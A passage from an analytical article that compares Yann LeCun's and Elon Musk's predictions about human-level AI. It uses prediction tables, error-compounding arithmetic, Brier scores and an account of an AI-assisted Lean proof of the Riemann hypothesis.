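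The arithmetic is correct, but LeCun himself called independence "a very strong assumption". In a critique, the software company Lokad also questions whether a single token can be wrong at all. If someone asks whether Laplace was a great mathematician, an answer that starts with "No" looks fatally wrong until it continues, "absolutely not, he was the greatest of his time!" Lokad accepts that the argument works for a task such as reciting the digits of pi, where one wrong digit spoils the answer, but most answers aren't like that.

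Models can also correct themselves. A model that writes out its working can detect a contradiction between two results and go back to fix it, so an early mistake need not make the final answer wrong. Accuracy then depends on how many mistakes go uncorrected, which can be far fewer than the model makes.

Repeated attempts also help if something can pick out the good ones. If one attempt succeeds 37 percent of the time, at least one of ten independent attempts will succeed about 99 percent of the time. An outside checker can help even more by checking the work in stages. Suppose the same 10,000-token answer is divided into ten parts of 1,000 tokens, and a program reliably accepts or rejects each part before the model moves on. Each part needs 2.7 attempts on average, so the whole answer takes about 27,000 tokens. Without these checks, the model would need about 22,000 complete attempts, or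 221 million tokens, to get one correct answer. The error rate per token is the same in both cases, but checking each part stops errors from accumulating.

The Riemann proof, with its 17 million lines of Lean code, is an extreme case of this. If each line were just one token and *p* stayed at 0.001, the chance of getting them all right in a single pass would be less than 1 in 10<sup>7,000</sup>. Claude did not need to do this, because it could try a step, check whether it worked and try again. Alpöge also steered it, as Marcus stressed.

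According to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge later admitted that his figure of 250,000 pages for the written version of the proof was a joke. The real figure was about 60,000, and he guessed that most of it was unnecessary. The length is therefore no great achievement in itself, but Lean checks the unnecessary steps too and rejects any that are invalid. The proof shows that a system built around an LLM can produce a very long piece of reasoning without a fatal error, which the simple formula would make practically impossible.

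It does not show that LLMs are reliable where no such checker exists. LeCun told Manyika that people can run programs and check proofs automatically, but most other outputs need a human judge. He added that there is always a "long tail" of unusual questions on which a model that seemed brilliant "suddenly looks totally stupid".

### LeCun's view of LLMs in 2026

LeCun's view of what LLMs can do has shifted. In March 2024 he told Fridman that they "can't really reason and they certainly can't plan". In February 2026 he acknowledged that AI had won mathematical Olympiads, and said that LLMs were largely information-retrieval systems "outside narrow domains", in the words of MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East. On 12 October in Seoul, he said that current AI replays knowledge that people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development, according to 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI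 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박* ("Yann LeCun: 'AI domination of humanity is science fiction'").

By then OpenAI had already published the Erdős and Navier–Stokes results and hundreds more, according to the timeline in De Toffoli and Duede's *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*. LeCun therefore made his explicit exception after those results and about five weeks before the Riemann proof. He did not invent it to save his theory, since he had already explained why proofs and programs are special in the conversation with Manyika, published in the Winter/Spring issue of a journal. But he had not predicted that LLMs would solve problems that had defeated mathematicians for generations.

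LeCun does not seem to have commented publicly on the Riemann proof. A news search in early December turned up no statement from him.

The exception weakens his wider claim, because an LLM cannot retrieve a proof that does not exist yet. LLMs must therefore be capable of more than repeating what people know. If they can produce new knowledge in two fields, they may fall short in others because there are too few ways to check their work, which is a different problem from the one LeCun describes.

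His main argument now concerns the physical world. An LLM cannot predict exactly which word comes next, but it can assign a probability to every token in a finite vocabulary. Video has no such vocabulary, and nobody knows a useful way to assign probabilities to all possible images. When a camera pans across a room, for example, a system cannot predict what the carpet will look like. LeCun told Fridman that he and his colleagues at Meta had worked on this problem for about ten years, and that their attempts to learn by predicting pixels had been "a complete failure". He told Manyika that cutting images into token-like pieces and feeding them to a large model does not work well either.

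He proposes a joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One neural network, the encoder, turns what the system observes into a simplified description that leaves out unpredictable details. Another network predicts how that description will change. LeCun compares this to the gas law in physics, which predicts a gas's pressure from its temperature and volume without tracking individual molecules. If the system also accounts for possible actions, it has the kind of world model LeCun wants for planning. The main difficulty in training is "collapse", in which the encoder gives every scene the same description, which makes prediction trivially easy but useless.

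LeCun supports this approach by comparing what a four-year-old has seen with what an LLM has read, but the comparison is weak. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* cites an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity that is a tenth of his, and adds that the useful information is probably far smaller. Lokad points out that people who are blind from birth receive none of this visual data and are no less intelligent, whereas children who grow up without language suffer badly. LeCun can answer that touch carries about as much information as sight, and that he asks only for some contact with reality, which could even be simulated. That position is reasonable, but it makes the quantity of data much less important.

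He also still objects to the "general" in AGI. He told Manyika that people can't have general intelligence, because a $30 gadget can beat them at chess. This objection is about what to call the goal and doesn't affect whether LLMs can reach it.

LeCun has made both narrow and broad versions of his claim that LLMs will never reach human intelligence. In the most cautious, quoted by HEC Paris, he says that "we are never going to reach human intelligence by training AI on text alone". That may well be true, but leading models also learn from images and from programs that test their answers, so it does not rule out human intelligence in the systems companies actually build. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports a July 2026 talk in which he argued more broadly that LLMs are useful and good with sequences of symbols but will not lead to real intelligence. His own company, AMI Labs, had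 by then raised a reported $1 billion to build an alternative, so he has a financial interest in being right, and companies that sell LLMs have one in his being wrong.

Whether the events of 2026 count against him depends partly on how "LLM" is defined. He told Manyika that a system that generates many candidate answers and uses a second network to choose the best is "no longer" a pure LLM. By that definition, the systems behind the mathematical results may already have changed their architecture in the way he demanded. His claim would then survive, but it would have little bearing on Claude or ChatGPT. By the ordinary definition, the systems behind those results are LLMs, and they have gone well beyond what he thought such systems could do in 2024.

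However, they have not reached human level by his standard, so his claim has not failed. It also cannot be confirmed by any particular date, because it is a claim about what will never happen. It would be refuted if a system built on an LLM could learn unfamiliar physical tasks about as quickly as a person does, without a separate world model of the kind he proposes. Nobody had built such a system by December 2026.

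## The two forecasting records compared

LeCun has repeatedly said that human-level AI would not arrive within a year or two, and so far he has been right each time. Nearly all of Musk's predictions whose dates have passed were wrong. Their records on longer-range predictions are closer. LeCun has made confident claims about what language models could never do, some of which were soon proved wrong. Musk once gave 2029 as his date for AGI, and that could still prove right.

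### Musk's dates

Musk predicted superhuman AI before he had an AI company to promote. In July 2020 he told Maureen Dowd of The New York Times that AI would be vastly smarter than humans in less than five years. In May 2022 he wrote on Twitter that he would be surprised if AGI had not arrived by 2029, and Morris notes that Musk predicted an earlier date in 2024. When he launched xAI in July 2023, he expected superintelligence in five or six years. That November, at The New York Times' DealBook Summit, he said that in less than three years AI would be able to write a novel as good as J. K. Rowling's, discover new physics or invent new technology.

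Between May 2022 and March 2024, Musk therefore moved his predicted date about four years earlier. ChatGPT came out during that time, so some revision was reasonable. Since March 2024, he has only moved the date later.

Musk gave his 10 percent estimate for Grok 5 in October 2025, and in December he said xAI could reach AGI as early as 2026 (Molla, 2026, *Musk says Tesla will be one of first companies to reach AGI*). In January 2026 he told the annual meeting in Davos that AI might be smarter than any human by the end of that year, and "no later than next year", according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He expected it to be smarter than all of humanity by 2030 or 2031. In July he told The Economist that AI "may exceed the sum of human intelligence" in about five years (Ingham, 2026, *Musk says AI will surpass human intelligence within five years*).

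On 31 August Musk wrote on X that AI would be able to do "anything digital" at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Free Press Journal's *'AI Will Do Anything Digital At A Superhuman Level By 2027-End'* (2026) adds a list of fields, including law, accounting and design, but the list comes from a summary circulating on X. Musk's post only excluded physical work, which he described as work that "requires shaping atoms".

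Three weeks later Musk dropped that limit. François Chollet, an AI researcher, had reposted his 2021 forecast that nearly every science would become a branch of computer science within 10 to 20 years. Musk replied that this was too conservative and that AI would surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027, or 2028 at the latest, according to Jin (2026) in *ИИ превзойдёт людей во всех областях к концу 2027 года* ("AI will surpass people in all fields by the end of 2027").

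| Date | Musk's prediction | Deadline | Outcome by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2020 | AI vastly smarter than humans | July 2025 | Wrong |
| May 2022 | AGI, or he would be surprised | 2029 | Too early to judge |
| July 2023 | Superintelligence in five or six years | 2028 or 2029 | Too early to judge |
| November 2023 | AI that matches Rowling's novels, discovers physics or invents technology | November 2026 | Wrong if he meant all three, arguable if one is enough |
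| March and April 2024 | AI smarter than any human | End of 2025, or April 2026 | Wrong |
| March 2024 | AI smarter than all humans combined | 2029 | Too early to judge |
| October 2025 | 10 percent chance that Grok 5 is AGI | None | Cannot be judged before Grok 5 comes out |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than any human, perhaps in 2026 | End of 2027 | Too early to judge |
| January 2026 | AI smarter than all of humanity | 2030 or 2031 | Too early to judge |
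| July 2026 | AI may exceed the sum of human intelligence | About July 2031 | Too early to judge |
| August 2026 | AI superhuman at anything digital | End of 2027 | Too early to judge |
| September 2026 | AI better than people in all fields | End of 2027, or 2028 | Too early to judge |
| October 2016 | A Tesla drives itself from Los Angeles to New York | End of 2017 | Wrong |
| April 2019 | More than a million Tesla robotaxis | End of 2020 | Wrong |
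| July 2020 | Basic functions of level-5 self-driving complete | End of 2020 | Wrong |
| January 2026 | Tesla robotaxis "very, very widespread" in the US | End of 2026 | 25 days left, and the service was still small in autumn |

The self-driving forecasts are useful because most of their deadlines have passed and people can easily see whether a car drives itself. Tesla only began running robotaxis without safety monitors in January 2026, more than five years after Musk had expected a million of them. Morris gives two examples of missed dates from outside AI. Musk originally said SpaceX would fly to Mars by 2024, and Tesla's Cybertruck came out more than two years late. The Cybertruck's release shows that Musk can miss a date and still deliver the product.

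### How far Musk's date slipped

Between 8 April 2024 and 31 August 2026, almost 29 months, Musk's main date moved back 24 months, from the end of 2025 to the end of 2027. It slipped by about 25 days for every month that passed. The date was about 21 months away when he gave it in April 2024, and 16 months away in August 2026. If it kept slipping at this rate, the predicted date would arrive in about 2034. That is an extrapolation from only two statements, not a forecast of when AI will get there.

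The wording also changed, from "smarter than any one human" to "anything digital". If the second standard is much harder to meet, part of the apparent delay comes from Musk predicting a more capable AI. Marcus wrote that Musk had "quietly" pushed the date from 2025 to 2027. That is a fair comparison of those two statements, but it omits the one in Davos, where Musk had already given the end of 2027 as his outer limit. Musk then moved that limit to 2028 in the September reply.

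Musk's forecast of when AI would surpass humanity as a whole slipped faster. In April 2024 he put it five years away. In January 2026 he again said "call it five years from now", and in July 2026 his estimate was still about five years. The predicted date had moved back 27 months, as much time as had passed since April 2024. His terms again varied, from "sentient compute" to the "sum of human intelligence", and "probably" became "may".

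Musk has also repeatedly linked AGI to xAI's next model. In September 2026, a user asked him how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, and he answered that Grok 5 would be AGI, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), a Chinese news report. Eleven months earlier, he had given Grok 5 a 10 percent chance of achieving AGI. Marcus points out in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that Musk was already talking about the singularity in 2017.

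### LeCun's dates

LeCun gave fewer dates than Musk and changed them less often, but his estimate moved earlier while Musk's moved later. In March 2024, the month of his "No" to Musk, he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that human-level AI would take at least a decade and probably much more. In October he wrote on X that it would take several years, if not a decade, and could take much longer, but would not happen in the next year or two. In seven months, the earliest date he seemed to consider realistic moved from 2034 to some time before 2030, if "several" means fewer than about five.

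LeCun's forecasts about language models were bolder. In January 2022, also on Fridman's podcast, he said that a model trained only on text, even a "GPT-5000", would never learn that an object on a table moves when you push the table, because he thought no text explained this. By 2023 OpenAI's models were correctly answering what would happen to the object. That doesn't show that they understood physics, and they could have learned the answer from LeCun's own description of the example. But he had chosen the example himself to illustrate what such models could never learn.

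In January 2025 LeCun told an audience in Davos that within five years nobody in their right mind would use LLMs as the central component of an AI system. Two months later, on the *Big Technology* podcast, he said that scaling up LLMs would not produce human-level AI within two years. He said the resulting system might feel like having a PhD at one's side, but it would really be a huge memory with good retrieval and could not invent solutions to new problems.

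| Date | LeCun's prediction | Deadline | Outcome by 6 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2022 | Text-trained models will never learn that an object moves with its table | None | Wrong about the answers models give |
| March 2024 | Human-level AI at least a decade away | Not before March 2034 | Too early to judge |
| April 2024 | No human-level AI in 2025 | End of 2025 | Right |
| October 2024 | No human-level AI in the next year or two | October 2026 | Right |
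| October 2024 | Human-level AI in several years, if not a decade, perhaps much later | About 2034, loosely | Too early to judge |
| January 2025 | Nobody sensible will build AI systems around LLMs | January 2030 | Too early to judge, but LLMs were still central |
| March 2025 | Scaled-up LLMs will not reach human level | March 2027 | Right so far |
| March 2025 | They will not invent solutions to new problems | March 2027 | Wrong in mathematics |
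| June 2026 | xAI will not be able to compete with OpenAI and Anthropic at the frontier | None | Right so far |

LeCun's claim about new problems is his clearest failure, because AI invented solutions to such problems in mathematics in 2026. He could defend the claim by saying that the systems involved were no longer pure LLMs, a distinction he has drawn elsewhere. But he was describing what the leading companies would be able to offer, and they offered systems that could do more than recall information.

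### Scoring the 2024 forecasts

A Brier score measures how far a forecaster's stated probability was from the outcome. If the probability is *p*, the score is (*p* − 1)² when the event happens and *p*² when it does not. Lower scores are better, and answering 50 percent to every question scores 0.25. Neither man gave a probability in spring 2024, so the figures below assume that Musk's "probably" meant 0.7 and that LeCun's "No" meant 0.05.

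| AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | Musk (assumed 0.7) | LeCun (assumed 0.05) |
|---|---|---|
| If a judge rules that it did not happen | 0.49 | 0.0025 |
| If a judge rules that it did | 0.09 | 0.9025 |

The ranking depends entirely on whether the judge rules that Musk's forecast came true, and so on the resolution criterion, the test for deciding this. A judge who is unsure can weight the two rows. If the chance that the forecast came true is *w*, Musk's expected score is 0.49 − 0.4*w* and LeCun's is 0.0025 + 0.9*w*. These are equal when *w* is 0.375, so LeCun does better if the judge puts the chance below 37.5 percent. On any reasonable reading of Musk's words, the chance is well below that for the end of 2025.

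The second row would apply if the judge allowed Musk until the end of 2026 and counted superhuman mathematics as enough. But giving LeCun the 0.9025 would then be unfair, because he had ruled out only 2025.

A single bad score is also weak evidence. A perfectly calibrated forecaster, whose 70 percent forecasts come true 70 percent of the time, will still score 0.49 on three in ten of them. A run of misses is stronger evidence. If Musk's three expired self-driving forecasts had each deserved a probability of 0.7, and had been independent, all three would have failed only 2.7 percent of the time. They weren't independent, since all three failed because of the same unsolved problem, so the real figure would be higher. But Musk often sounded far more certain than 70 percent. Marcus links to a compilation of Musk's predictions that includes phrases such as "for sure" and "I am extremely confident".

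By the same arithmetic, LeCun's "never", taken literally, is a forecast of zero probability, which gets the worst possible score of 1 if the event happens. Musk's hedges reduce the penalty when his AGI forecasts fail. LeCun hedged his dates in a similar way, but he was much less careful about what LLMs could not learn.

### The bets Musk did not take

Marcus offered to bet Musk a million dollars against the 2024 forecast and again against the "anything digital" forecast of 2026. Musk answered neither offer. If he believed the event was 70 percent likely, an even bet would have been worth $400,000 to him on average.

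A million dollars cannot have mattered much to Musk. Ingham reports that he became the world's first trillionaire in June 2026, when SpaceX went public, though his fortune later fell back below a trillion dollars. A million dollars is one millionth of a trillion. He may have ignored Marcus because he doubted his own forecast or because he didn't want to give a critic publicity, but his silence doesn't show which.

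More importantly, without a bet, Musk and Marcus never had to agree in writing on what "smarter than any one human" meant or who would decide. Agreed terms would have made most of the later argument about whether the forecast came true unnecessary. LeCun's forecasts about LLMs have the same defect, because he never specified in them what counts as an LLM.

### What each man stood to gain

Marcus argues that Musk's errors always go in the direction that raises the value of his companies. The timing of Musk's forecasts often fits that argument. When he made his 2024 forecast, he was trying to raise billions for xAI, at a valuation of up to $18 billion according to Morris. By August 2026 xAI belonged to SpaceX, by then a publicly traded company, and a forecast of superhuman AI within 16 months helps to justify its spending on computing. Tesla's value also depends heavily on self-driving cars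 and robots.

But self-interest does not fully explain Musk's forecasts. When he predicted in 2020 that AI would become vastly smarter than people in less than five years, he had left OpenAI and xAI did not exist. He meant the forecast largely as a warning. He has since put the chance that AI wipes out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, an estimate unlikely to attract investors. He may be too optimistic about how fast engineers can solve hard problems, at his own companies and elsewhere.

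LeCun's incentives changed when he moved from Meta to AMI Labs. At Meta, he called LLMs a dead end while the company was spending heavily on its Llama models, so that opinion did not help sell Meta's products. His view that human-level AI was distant did suit Meta, because it weakened the case for strict rules on the models the company gave away. At AMI Labs, his opinion and his financial interest coincide.

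In June 2026 LeCun told CNBC that xAI was "kind of a failure" and would not be able to compete at the frontier. Constantin's *Yann LeCun calls xAI a 'failure', warns of AI bubble* (2026) pointed out that he was selling the alternative. LeCun's reasons concerned staff and money, not the limits of LLMs. He said that the founding team had left or "was fired", and that Musk's treatment of them made it hard to hire good people. TechSpot's *Yann LeCun says xAI is "kind of a failure"* (2026) adds his remark that xAI rents out its data centers because it can't recoup their cost any other way, and reports that SpaceX's AI segment lost $2.5 billion in the first quarter.

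Musk's own ranking in September partly supports LeCun. He placed Grok 4.7 roughly level with Anthropic's Opus 5.0 and hoped that Grok 4.9 might match the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. But a company that is behind can still catch up, and its troubles have no bearing on whether AI in general will surpass people soon.

LeCun also warned that OpenAI and Anthropic would have to raise prices or cut costs, or there would be "a big bubble explosion". He gave no date, and almost any future would fit one of the three outcomes.

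### The case for each record

In Davos, Musk defended his optimism by saying that, for quality of life, it is better "to err on the side of being an optimist and wrong" than to be a pessimist and right. That may be good advice for living, but it doesn't help someone decide when to hire, invest or pass a law.

A better defence of Musk is that he was right about the direction. People who took his 2024 forecast seriously would have expected AGI too early, but the mathematical results of autumn 2026 would have surprised them less than they surprised most experts. When people are preparing for a dangerous technology, a warning that comes two years early can do much less harm than one that comes two years late.

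LeCun's short-term denials were correct when many people in the industry were promising otherwise. He deserves some credit for this, but less than it may seem, because someone who says "not next year" every year will be right every year except one, and will give no warning of that one. LeCun's denials were more informative than that because he gave reasons, which other people could check as well as the date. Some of his reasons were poor, but the gap he described between AI's abilities with symbols and with the physical world was real and lasted through 2026.

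Neither man has been open about changing his mind. In Davos, Musk gave his new date without mentioning the old one, which had passed three weeks earlier. LeCun presented mathematics and programming as exceptions to his view, without saying that he had expected less of AI in those fields.

Ranking the forecasts by distance from the true date could also reverse the Brier score ranking. In 2024, Musk predicted the end of 2025, and the earliest date LeCun gave Fridman that spring was March 2034. The midpoint is early February 2030. If AI surpasses the smartest human at everything, including physical skills, before then, Musk's date will have been closer, even though he was wrong about 2025 and LeCun was right. The looser estimate LeCun gave in October 2024 would do better on this measure.
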